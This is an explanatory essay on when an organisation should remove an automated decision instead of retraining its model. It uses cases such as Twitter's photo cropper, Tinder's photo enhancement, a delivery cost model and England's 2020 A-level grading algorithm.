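# When to remove an automated decision instead of retraining the model that makes it

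## What it means to take a decision away from a model

An automated decision is a choice that software makes and carries out without waiting for a person to approve it. Banks automate decisions about which card payments to block, and social networks automate decisions about which posts to show first. When such a decision does harm, the organisation running the software can improve how the software decides or stop it from deciding.

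Suppose a photo-sharing app's feed has room only for wide, short previews, so a program chooses which part of each tall photo to show. The program relies on a model, a mathematical function whose settings come from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. In this case, the examples record where people looked when they viewed pictures. If the previews of group photos keep showing some people's faces and cutting out others, the owner can gather more varied examples and retrain the model, which means recomputing its settings, so that it chooses better. Or the owner can stop using the model to choose, and either show the whole photo or let the person posting it choose the crop. Twitter faced this decision with its own cropping program.

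### The four parts of an automated decision

Cropping a photo looks like a single act, but it has four parts, and each can go wrong while the others work.

The model's prediction is a score for each region of the photo that estimates how likely viewers are to look there. A rule then turns the scores into an action by centring the preview on the region with the highest score. The app could apply a different rule to the same scores, such as showing the whole photo whenever two faces have nearly equal scores. The default is what happens when the user chooses nothing, which in this app is the crop. The person affected may be the one posting the photo, but may also be the friend whom the preview leaves out.

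A model's predictions can be accurate even when the rule that acts on them is wrong. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability $p$ that a payment is fraudulent. Blocking an honest payment costs $a$, and letting a fraudulent one through costs $b$. Blocking costs less on average when $pb > (1-p)a$, or $p > a/(a+b)$. If the bank sets $a$ at £2 and $b$ at £98, it should block any payment with a fraud probability above 2%. Now suppose the bank has underestimated the cost of stranding an honest customer abroad, and $a$ should be £42. The right threshold is then 30%. At 2%, the bank blocks too many payments even if the model's probabilities are exact, and retraining the model will not change the threshold.

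Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study how to choose the prediction and the threshold together. One of their examples is a US guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. They object that such thresholds are often set by convention and are the same for everybody, although the best threshold can differ between groups of patients. They also find that, given unlimited data, a model of the right form combined with the right thresholds leaves no avoidable loss. But when the form of the model is wrong, as they think it commonly is, the thresholds that would suit a correct model may no longer be the best ones. So an owner who retrains a model may also need to revisit the threshold, which retraining alone does not do.

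Defaults and affected people are even more separate from the model. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use "default" for the course a process takes when nobody outside it steps in, and product design determines that course. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that the person using a workplace AI system is not always the one who set its autonomy, gains from it or answers for the consequences. The same is true outside the workplace, as in the photo app, where the friend in the picture has no controls.

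Retraining changes the prediction but not the rule, the default or the position of the person affected. Sometimes the prediction is what needs changing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside test of a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital. A better model would help there. But the paper also cites a trial in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, and better recommendations would have changed little unless caseworkers acted on them.

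### Removal, repair and fallback

Repair means keeping a decision automated while changing the model, its data or its rules. Retraining is one kind of repair, and moving the bank's threshold from 2% to 30% is another. Removal, or de-automation, means stopping a system from making a decision it used to make, regardless of who or what decides afterwards. The fallback is whatever replaces the system's decision, which can be a choice by the user or an employee, a fixed rule, or nothing if the step is dropped.

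Removal is narrower than abandonment. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 contested algorithms, uses "abandonment" for any choice to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its harms, including a choice never to build it. Removal applies only to a decision that software already makes, and the software may go on doing everything else it did before.

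It takes five main forms. The examples that follow are invented.

The owner can delete the step that requires the decision. A gym's app uses a model to choose when to send each member a message urging them to exercise. Members find the messages nagging, so the gym stops sending them, and neither a model nor a person has to choose the time anymore.

The owner can also take some cases away from the model and let it keep deciding the rest. For example, a town council might translate its whole website by machine. If several families lose their housing benefit because of a mistranslated deadline, the council could keep the program for news and events and pay a translator for the pages about benefits.

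A fixed rule can replace the model. Suppose a clinic books appointments using a model that predicts who will fail to turn up, and patients with unstable jobs end up with the worst slots. The clinic then goes back to booking patients in the order their referrals arrived. This is easy to confuse with repair because software still does the booking, but it counts as removal because a prediction no longer feeds the decision. If the clinic had kept the model and only limited how far a patient could drop down the queue, that would have been repair.

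Most people probably think first of handing the decision to staff. For example, an online shop that used a model to accept or refuse refund claims might have a clerk read and decide them instead.

Finally, the owner can let the user decide, as when the photo app lets the person posting draw the frame. This option also needs a default, since many people won't draw a frame. If the default is the model's crop, the model still decides for all of those people. Showing the whole photo by default takes the decision away from the model.

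It is also unclear what a shop has removed when it gives decisions to a clerk who sees the model's verdict beside each claim and nearly always agrees with it. Baum and Laux point to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though another party uses the score. An owner who says that people now decide should therefore be able to say what those people see and how often they disagree with the model.

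### Automation comes in degrees

Engineers have tried for decades to rank the arrangements between a program that does nothing and one that does everything. The best-known scale, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and may inform the person afterwards. It always does so at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when the program itself determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

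Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An owner removing a decision can therefore lower the level of one function and leave the others alone. The photo app could still score regions and show the highest-scoring one as a faint outline, while the person posting chooses the frame. Analysis would stay highly automated, and choosing an action would drop to level 4.

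Baum and Laux argue that, among the ten levels, the step from 5 to 6 differs in kind from the others. At level 5 the person is a gate, meaning that nothing happens without their approval. At level 6 the person is a switch, able to divert a process that otherwise runs without them. On this view, the line that matters for removal lies between those two levels, since a system that needs approval cannot put its choice into effect alone. Which side of the line a system falls on depends on the decision. In their example, a single car needs the driver to confirm lane changes, picks a route that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so it makes little sense to ask whether the car as a whole is automated. A gate is defined only by its causal position, so a clerk who approves every claim unread still counts as one. Requiring approval therefore does not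 guarantee that anyone is exercising judgement.

AI agents have made the question of degree more pressing. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and one request can lead to dozens of small decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The paper compares the levels using the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

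| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. |
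| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for things like a password, an obstacle it cannot get past, or a sign-off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and use an emergency off-switch. |

The table supports the main argument of Feng and colleagues, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very able agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run unsupervised on a small, well-defined job. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes other scales that tie autonomy to capability. Some measure autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, and in one, autonomy is expected to rise as AI grows more capable. If Feng and colleagues are right, taking a decision away from an agent does not have to mean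 that the agent was not good enough, as it would if autonomy depended only on capability. The owner may have other reasons, such as who should answer for the result.

Their argument has some support in practice. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two agents in use at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. One finds and fills gaps in drilling data. They rate it able to run open-ended workflows alone, but the company lets it act only under supervision because unsupervised repairs could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other could act under supervision, but the company only allows it to advise, partly because nobody can correct the size of a piece of equipment once it is down a well. Under their scheme, the company can also move an agent from acting to advising without reassessing what the agent can do. They describe the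 company's choices but not the results, so it is unclear whether the limits prevented any errors.

The level of autonomy can vary within one product, depending on the user's settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each action and relied on interrupting the agent instead, though they may have differed from other users from the start. Autonomy can also vary between modes of the same product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026)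 applied the five levels to 30 products as they stood in December 2025, and found that ordinary chat could be at level 1 while a "deep research" mode in the same product reached levels 3 to 5. Feng helped write both the index and the work that sets out the levels, so the index is not an independent check on the scale.

Autonomy is not completely separate from capability, though. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on the autonomy an organisation may grant. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes a set score, and the involvement needed at that point determines the level. Two agents with identical designs would get different levels if one were better at the task. It seems safer to say that capability limits which levels are sensible,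 and that the developer, the deploying organisation and the user choose among those.

### Three questions for the person who must choose

Someone deciding between removal and repair has to ask whether repair can work, whether the fallback is better, and how anyone will know.

Whether fixing a model can work depends on which part of the decision causes the harm. If a model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, the problem is its predictions, and more or better data may improve them. The cause is less clear in the photo app. Retraining may help if the model favours some faces because its training examples did. But if the problem is that any narrow preview of a group photo must leave somebody out, even a perfect model can't fix it.

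People tend not to ask what would replace the model, perhaps because they can see the model's errors but not those of its replacement. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without its model. For decisions about whom to hold in jail before trial, the alternative is the judge's discretion, which may be more or less biased than the model. Keeping both the person and the model does not guarantee better decisions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. People missed some of the AI's errors and sometimes changed correct answers into wrong ones. Feng and colleagues likewise allow that a user's interventions may make an agent's work worse on very complex material. Removing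 the model's decision can also lead to displaced harm, which is harm that reappears elsewhere. For example, a user who crops a photo in a hurry may mistakenly cut out the same friend the model would have cut out.

Liu and colleagues complain that organisations mostly judge these systems on predictive accuracy and have no way to check whether anyone's life improved. Such checks are possible. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested it had little or no effect on their success. Accuracy is an even worse guide after a removal, because a model that no longer makes decisions has no errors to count, whatever happens to the people affected. The photo app's owner would have to count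 something that can be measured with or without the model, such as the share of group photos whose preview leaves someone out.

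## Testing whether retraining can remove the harm

Twitter, now called X, stopped using a model to crop users' photos in 2021, and three of its employees published a study of what had been wrong with the model. They measured how unequally it treated people and looked for the cause. Then they asked whether the harm would remain if the model treated people equally. The same steps can help the owners of many other automated decisions choose between retraining the model and removing the decision.

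### How the cropper worked

Twitter used to crop photos around any faces that a detector found. In January 2018, it announced that it was switching to cropping by saliency, which is how likely people are to look at a given part of a picture (Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*).

*Image Cropping on Twitter*, by the Twitter employees Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), describes how the program cropped photos. Twitter trained a neural network on three public datasets that record where people's eyes rest when they look at pictures. The network gave a saliency score to each point on a grid laid over the photo. The program then trimmed either the height or the width of the photo, keeping the highest-scoring point in the frame. It repeated this for each preview shape that different screens needed. If the left and right halves of the photo had nearly matching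 scores, the program instead cropped around the middle. The person posting could not change the crop.

In September 2020, Twitter users began posting images containing a light-skinned face and a dark-skinned face, and reported that the preview showed the lighter one. The best-known example was a tall strip with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell. Other users complained that previews of women centred on their bodies and cut off their heads. Users also objected that they had no say in how their own photos appeared.

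### Measuring the disparity

A few striking images can't establish a pattern, because people share the ones that surprise them. Yee and colleagues therefore needed a definition of equal treatment and many photos.

The definition they chose is demographic parity. When the model has to choose between two people from different groups, it should leave out members of each group about equally often. Write $R=1$ when the highest-scoring point falls on a person, and $A$ for that person's group. The cropper fails demographic parity for group $a$ compared with group $b$ if

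$$\frac{P(R=1\mid A=a)}{P(R=1\mid A=b)} \le 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount of inequality the evaluator will tolerate. One of the two people wins each time, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the evaluator sets $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the cropper fails when group $a$ wins about 44% of the time or less.

Yee and colleagues used celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database that also records many celebrities' gender and ethnic group. They compared all six pairings of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pairing, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the model and noted which photo contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. When white women were paired with Black men, the highest-scoring point was in the woman's photo in 63.5% of draws, with a margin of error of one percentage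 point, and in the man's in 36.5%, a man-to-woman ratio of 0.57. In general, the model strongly favoured women over men and, to a smaller degree, white people over Black people.

The one-point margin of error understates the uncertainty because it covers only random sampling within this collection. The smallest group had just 213 photos, so each appeared about 47 times in a comparison. Celebrity photos also differ from what most people post. The result is good evidence that the model treated these groups unequally, but weaker evidence of how large the inequality was on Twitter.

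To check the complaint about women's bodies, Yee and colleagues picked 100 photos of women and 100 of men. Each photo had more than one area of high saliency and was tall enough that it probably showed the whole body. At most 3 of the 100 crops for each gender missed the head. Those crops landed on areas such as badges and the numbers on sports shirts, and the pattern was the same for men and women.

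Prabhu and colleagues got a very different result from the same cropper. Many of the photos in the complaints came from red-carpet events, so the team collected 336 full-length photos of women standing in front of logo-covered walls at such events. The crop centred on the woman's body instead of her face in 138 of them (41%), and the rate varied from 19% in one album to 79% in another. The highest-scoring point was often on a logo that happened to be level with the woman's body. An owner who had seen only the celebrity test would have concluded that the fault was rare, so it is worth testing a model on the kind of material people complained about as well as on a general sample.

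### Tracing the disparity to its source

Part of the disparity came from the rule for choosing the crop. The program crops around the highest score, a method known as argmax, so a tiny lead has the same effect as a huge one. If one person in a photo scores 0.80 and the other 0.79, the program crops around the first person every time someone posts that photo. If it instead chose between them at random in proportion to their scores, it would choose the first person 50.3% of the time.

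The effect also appears across many photos. Suppose faces in one group score 0.52 on average and those in another score 0.50, and the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-score rule chooses a face from the first group over one from the second about 61% of the time, compared with about 51% under proportional chance.

Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias. They illustrate it with a photo of several AI researchers in which many points have nearly equal scores. Cropping around the second-highest point instead of the highest moves the preview from the people at the bottom of the photo to those at the top. They suspect that sharing makes the problem worse, since a few photos get most of the shares and every copy has the same crop. Viewers may then link an event with the one person they keep seeing. This is plausible, but Yee and colleagues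 did not measure how much of the disparity the rule caused and left that to later work.

The scores also differed between groups. When Yee and colleagues ran the model on each photo separately and compared the top scores, women still had an advantage over men. But white men's advantage over Black men reversed, and white women's advantage over Black women shrank. Joining two photos had changed their scores, so the score of a face depends partly on what surrounds it.

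Yee and colleagues think the most likely reason is contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out more. In an informal test that Prabhu ran in 2020, with 92 pairs of faces on a white background, Twitter's cropper favoured Black faces, as this explanation would predict. But a later and larger test by Prabhu and colleagues, which put a white gap between the faces, found that the cropper heavily favoured white women over Black men. This later result is a reason to treat the explanation as speculative, as Yee and colleagues do themselves.

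Whether retraining could work depends on the cause of the disparity. If the training data contained too few dark-skinned people, Twitter could have collected more data that included them. If contrast is responsible, more faces may not help, because people may actually look at areas of high contrast, and a model that predicts gaze well will reproduce that. Yee and colleagues did not study whether the eye-tracking data contributed to the disparity. They also did not retrain the model and test it again, so they can't argue for removal on the grounds that retraining failed.

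### Trying a different model

The closest thing to a test of repair is Prabhu and colleagues' comparison with croppers from Google and Apple. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a set of photos of volunteers taken under controlled conditions. For each pair of groups, they made 500 images, each with two faces stacked and a blank space between them, in the same layout as the Obama and McConnell image. The results for three of the six pairs follow.

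| Cropper | White woman or Black man | White man or Black man | White woman or white man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 448 to 52 | 294 to 206 | 351 to 149 |
| Google | 99 to 299, neither in 102 | 128 to 265, neither in 107 | 119 to 287, neither in 94 |
| Apple | 111 to 389 | 137 to 363 | 183 to 317 |

In all three pairs, Twitter's cropper favored one group and the other two croppers favored the other. Replacing Twitter's model with either of them would have shifted the disadvantage to the other group in each pair. Google's cropper also cut out both faces in about a fifth of the images and showed the blank space between them.

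This doesn't prove that no model could treat the groups equally, since the three companies may not have trained their croppers to do so. But a retrained cropper could pass a parity test on one collection of photos and fail on another. Prabhu and colleagues found that small changes to an image's shape, lighting or background could drastically alter which people the cropper kept in the frame, and they warn that a company could choose test conditions to support whatever conclusion it wanted.

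Crops that cut off women's heads look much easier to fix. On the 336 red-carpet photos, Google's cropper failed to include the whole face in only three. Prabhu and colleagues also applied Twitter's own cropping rule to Apple's saliency scores, and every crop was centred on the face, so the improvement over Twitter must have come from the scores. They caution that seven albums and one preview shape are not enough evidence that the other croppers are better. Even so, if the complaint about women's bodies had been the only one, a better model would have been the obvious thing to try.

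### Setting the disparity to zero

Yee and colleagues argue that Twitter's cropper would still cause harm even if retraining made it treat every group equally. Suppose Twitter instead tossed a fair coin to choose whom to show in each photo of two people. This would achieve perfect parity between groups, but any preview with room for only one person would still leave the other out.

Yee and colleagues worry that leaving people out of a preview can cause representational harm, which is harm done by how a person or group is shown rather than by what they are given or denied. They define it more narrowly, as harm from a depiction that reinforces a group's subordination, for example by stereotyping its members or rarely showing them. They also argue that it can lead to material losses. They cite search advertising, where names that people perceive as Black were more likely to bring up ads about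 arrest records, which could hurt someone looking for a job.

Demographic parity can't detect this kind of harm reliably, because the meaning of a crop depends on the photo. Yee and colleagues ask readers to imagine a photo of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, who could be either software engineers or criminals. The harm would presumably come from leaving out the darker-skinned person if they are engineers, and from showing only that person if they are criminals. Demographic parity counts only which person the crop keeps, so it treats the same crop identically in both cases.

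Similarly, a program that cut off men's and women's heads equally often would satisfy parity, but viewers would see the two kinds of crop differently because the media have so often presented women as sexual objects. Viewers also would not know that the program had chosen the crop because of a number on the person's shirt.

Yee and colleagues also object to the system's underlying assumption that every photo has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, that eye-tracking data can reveal. The model predicts where viewers will look, but the person posting may want to draw attention to something else, like a small sign in the background that makes the photo funny. Even perfect predictions of gaze would not show that the sign matters to the person posting.

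An owner can therefore test whether retraining would be enough by imagining the measured fault fixed and asking what harm remains. If the sepsis model described earlier missed nobody and raised no false alarms, little harm would remain, so repair makes sense. The cropper would still leave people out of previews for reasons that neither they nor the person posting had any part in.

The test alone can't determine whether to retrain the model or remove the automated decision. It may show that retraining would leave some harm, but not how much, and the fallback may leave some too. Whether the remaining harm justifies removal depends on the drawbacks of each option.

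### Photos with one obvious subject

One reasonable objection is that all this concerns a minority of photos. A person who posts a portrait, a dog or a plate of food probably wants the preview to show it, and a model that finds it saves them from choosing the crop themselves. Yee and colleagues partly agree, and rate the cropper's results as satisfactory for most photos, assuming that most have a single area of high saliency. They also say that automatic cropping could suit settings with less sensitive content or smaller audiences than Twitter's. But they don't count how many photos on Twitter contain several people, and the cropper's usefulness depends heavily on that number.

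The reply rebuts the claim that no photo has a best crop, since a portrait against a blank wall does have one. It is a weaker defence of the model, which often gave its highest score to a logo in the red-carpet photos, even though each had one subject that was obvious to any human viewer. The reply doesn't help with the group photos.

It does suggest treating the two kinds of photo differently. Yee and colleagues mention a hybrid in which the program crops as before but asks the user to confirm when the top-scoring points are spread across the picture, so most people would never see the question. It would probably also have caught many of the red-carpet failures, because the face and the logos would both have scored high.

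In a more ambitious repair, Twitter could have changed what the model predicts by training it on crops that people chose for their own photos. This would address the mismatch between where viewers look and what the person posting wants. Yee and colleagues don't include it among their alternatives. The retrained model might do well on average, but it would still impose the usual choice on people who wanted something unusual, and they would discover the crop only after posting. To prevent that, the app would have to show them the crop first and let them change it, which would make the model's crop a suggestion and leave the decision to the user.

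### Six ways to fit a photo into a preview

Yee and colleagues compare Twitter's cropper with five alternatives. In the table, "risk" means the risk of treating people unequally when a photo has several high-scoring points.

| Approach | User's control | Risk | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest score, as Twitter did | None | High | Small differences in scores become systematic |
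| Pick a point at random, in proportion to the scores | None | Reduced | The same photo can get different crops, and some will show nothing of interest |
| Crop around an average of the high-scoring points | None | Reduced | The crop can land between two people, and small edits can shift it |
| Offer the user several high-scoring points | Some | Greatly reduced | More options mean more work, and none may suit |
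| Let the user pick any point | Full | None | A nuisance for people who don't care about the crop |
| Show the whole photo, with padding if necessary | The photo appears as posted | None | Very tall or wide photos shrink until they are hard to read, and padding wastes space |

These ratings are judgements and not measurements, and Yee and colleagues recommend studies with users to check them.

Picking at random and averaging both repair the rule, so Twitter could have adopted either without retraining. In the earlier example with average scores of 0.52 and 0.50, picking at random cut the first group's share from 61% to 51%, which is close to parity. But random crops fail the zero-disparity test as clearly as the coin does. They also make the app less predictable, because the same photo posted twice may get two different previews. When two people stand apart, averaging could produce previews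 like the blank ones from Google's cropper.

Offering several points lets the user make the final choice, but only from options the model generates. A face with low scores may not be among them. Yee and colleagues note that someone would have to decide how many points to show and how to keep them from clustering in one part of the photo.

The last two approaches take the decision away from the model completely and have the same risk in the table, but they don't protect everyone in the photo equally. Letting the person posting pick the point protects that person from an unwanted crop, but not a friend they decide to cut out. Showing the whole photo protects both of them and requires no effort from users, whereas picking a point takes one action per photo.

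### What Twitter did, and when

Twitter committed to changing how it cropped photos before Yee and colleagues' study came out, so the commitment did not depend on the study finding that repair would fail. In October 2020, soon after the complaints, the company promised to rely less on the cropper and to give users more choice over their crops and a preview before posting. Yee and colleagues collected their celebrity photos in November. Twitter began testing uncropped photos with a small group of users in March 2021 and released the change to everyone in May, the same month the study came out.

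The study therefore can't have prompted the promise, and its authors were working for a company that had already decided. That is a reason to read their recommendation with some care, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. The study also reports results that partly favoured the model, such as the low rate of missing heads. Still, Twitter is not an example of a firm that gave up on repair after trying it.

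The change was close to the last approach in the table and took the saliency model out of cropping, but some photos were still cropped. Very long or wide photos, which Yee and colleagues describe as challenging edge cases, can be too small to read when shown whole. A fixed rule, such as keeping the middle of the photo, can crop these without a model, although it will sometimes cut people out too. Twitter published no measure of whether harm fell after the change.

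### Automatic touch-ups on Tinder

The dating app Tinder ran into a similar problem in 2026, with a model that altered users' photos instead of cropping them. Tinder announced the tool in March, and Gizmodo's *Tinder's Solution to Dating App Burnout Is More AI* reported that testing would start in parts of the US within weeks. According to Tinder's help page, *Photo Enhance*, the tool automatically sharpens and adjusts the brightness of eligible profile photos, and users can compare the two versions and restore the original. Tinder says the tool is not designed to change anyone's features or skin tone, and that an automatic check confirms the result still looks like the same person.

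But users complained of lighter skin, missing freckles and teeth added to closed-mouth smiles, according to the news report *When AI Tries to Improve Us*. One user, Jeni Rubin, opened the app after a month away and found an edited photo. "Those are not my teeth," she said, according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*. Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos* quotes another user who describes waking up to a profile photo with waxy skin and a swollen eyelid. Tinder paused the tool in 13 US states while it reviewed the edits and worked on its safeguards.

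Tinder defended the launch by saying that, in its own testing, more than 90% of users who received an edited photo kept it and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate. But Creative Bloq's *unwanted AI images are freaking people out* reports that users learned of an edit only once the new photo was live, so a user who did nothing counted as keeping the photo, whether they liked it or hadn't noticed it. To flag a photo, users had to look at it closely and make the effort to report it. The overall figures also don't show whether the tool lightened dark skin more often than it altered other people's faces. To find out, Tinder would have to compare groups, as Yee and colleagues did.

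If the tool worked exactly as Tinder intended, making photos brighter and sharper without changing anyone's face, most of the complaints would disappear. Tinder would still have replaced people's photos without asking, but many users probably wouldn't mind much about a small adjustment to the lighting. The case for repair is therefore stronger than it was for Twitter's cropper, where serious objections would have remained even if the model were perfect.

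Tinder could also easily meet the remaining objection by keeping the model, showing each user the edited version and publishing it only if they accept. That would count as removal, because the model would no longer decide what appears on the profile, but users would keep whatever benefit the edits bring. Global Dating Insights expects the pause to end with a change like this to how users opt in. Tinder says it plans to strengthen its safeguards, which would address the quality of the edits but would not by itself require the app to ask users before publishing them.

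For some features, a better model would increase the harm. *When AI Tries to Improve Us* reports that Meta withdrew Muse Image in July 2026, within days of launching it. The feature let people generate pictures by typing a prompt and tagging any adult's public Instagram account. Critics objected that strangers could make images of people without their permission. Retraining the model to produce more accurate likenesses would have made those images more convincing.

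## Comparing removal with retraining and with human judgement

The owner of a model can check whether retraining would leave any harm behind by imagining a perfect repair, as Yee and colleagues did with Twitter's cropper. The owner still has to compare that harm with the effects of having people decide instead, since people also make mistakes and deciding takes them time.

### Adding up the costs

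Retraining costs something even if the engineers work for nothing. The faulty model usually goes on deciding until its replacement is ready, and the replacement may be no better. Suppose a model makes $N$ decisions a month and gets a share $e_m$ of them wrong, and each error costs $L$ on average. Retraining takes $d$ months and has a chance $q$ of lowering the error rate to $e_r$. Over $T$ months, the expected cost is

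$$C_{\text{retrain}} = NL\,\big[\,d\,e_m + (T-d)\,(q\,e_r + (1-q)\,e_m)\,\big].$$

The first term covers the errors made while everyone waits, and the second covers the errors afterwards, averaged over success and failure. If the owner instead removes the decision, the fallback gets a share $e_f$ wrong and uses up time worth $w$ on each decision, so

$$C_{\text{remove}} = NT\,(L\,e_f + w).$$

A hypothetical delivery company uses a model to choose where drivers leave each parcel. The model makes 100,000 decisions a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A badly placed parcel costs $40 on average, so these 500 errors cost $20,000 a month. Retraining would take four months and has an even chance of cutting the error rate to 0.2%.

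The four months of waiting cost $80,000. The other eight months of the year cost $64,000 if the repair works and $160,000 if it fails, or $112,000 on average. The average total for the year is therefore $192,000, plus the cost of the retraining itself.

The company could let customers choose the spot instead. They choose wrongly in 0.1% of cases, which costs $48,000 a year. Their time adds to that cost. If it is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second, the yearly total is $78,000 if they tap a spot on a short list, which takes 5 seconds, and $228,000 if they type instructions, which takes 30 seconds. Removal costs the same as retraining if choosing takes 24 seconds.

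The odds of a successful repair matter much more at 30 seconds than at 5. At 30 seconds, retraining is cheaper if its chance of success is better than one in eight. At 5 seconds, it can't be cheaper, because even an instant and certain repair would leave $96,000 of errors.

The company can also do both. It lets customers make the choice while it retrains the model, and it puts the model back only if retraining fixes the problem.

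| Option | Cost over a year at 5 seconds | Cost over a year at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Retrain while the model keeps deciding | $192,000 | $192,000 |
| Let customers choose all year | $78,000 | $228,000 |
| Let customers choose, and restore the model only if the repair succeeds | $84,000 | $184,000 |

At 30 seconds, the combined plan is the cheapest of the four. With these numbers, it is the best choice whenever customers need between 8 and 32 seconds. Customers who need less than 8 seconds do better than even the repaired model, and if they need more than 32, their time costs more than the faulty model's mistakes.

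These totals combine the company's costs, which include most of the lost parcels, with the value of the time customers spend choosing. If the company looked only at its own budget, it would put the cost of removal at $48,000 however long customers took, and it might give them a task that used up time worth more than the money the model wasted.

The delay can also last much longer than the engineering work. Johnson and colleagues describe an algorithm in Arkansas that cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, US public health insurance for people with low incomes. One recipient wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to assessment by people. State officials resisted, and the algorithm stayed in use until a state court invalidated it three years after its introduction. For the people who lost care, all of that time belongs in $d$, whether or not anyone was working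 on a repair.

The result is most sensitive to how often people get the decision wrong, which is probably what owners know least about. If the parcel customers err in 0.15% of cases instead of 0.1%, a month of 30-second choices costs $21,000, more than the faulty model. The example assumed that people do better than the model.

### England's A-level grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's A levels because of the pandemic. These exams decide most school leavers' university places in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them, so it asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have got and to rank the students in each subject.

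Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how its algorithm used teachers' proposed grades and rankings. For each school and subject, the algorithm started from the grades of past students and adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the resulting set of grades in order of the teacher's ranking. If a class of 30 was due three A*s, the top grade, the three highest-ranked students received them. In a class of that size, the teacher's proposed grades made no difference. Where a school had very few students in a subject, its past results were too limited to rely on, so students got the teacher's grade or a blend of that and the algorithm's grade.

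Ofqual had good reason not to rely on the teachers' grades alone. In earlier studies of teachers' predictions, about half were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Every year some students have a bad day, so grades based on good days come out too high overall. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of entries at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%.

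Ofqual also tested the algorithm on the 2019 results. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. But the test assumed that teachers ranked their students correctly, which nobody could check in 2020. Accuracy to within one grade is also a loose standard, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

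Students received their results on 13 August 2020. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. Figures in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) imply that about two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. Four days later, Ofqual withdrew the algorithm's grades. The government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, cited "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Each student got the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, so the algorithm still decided the grades it had raised, about 2% of the total.

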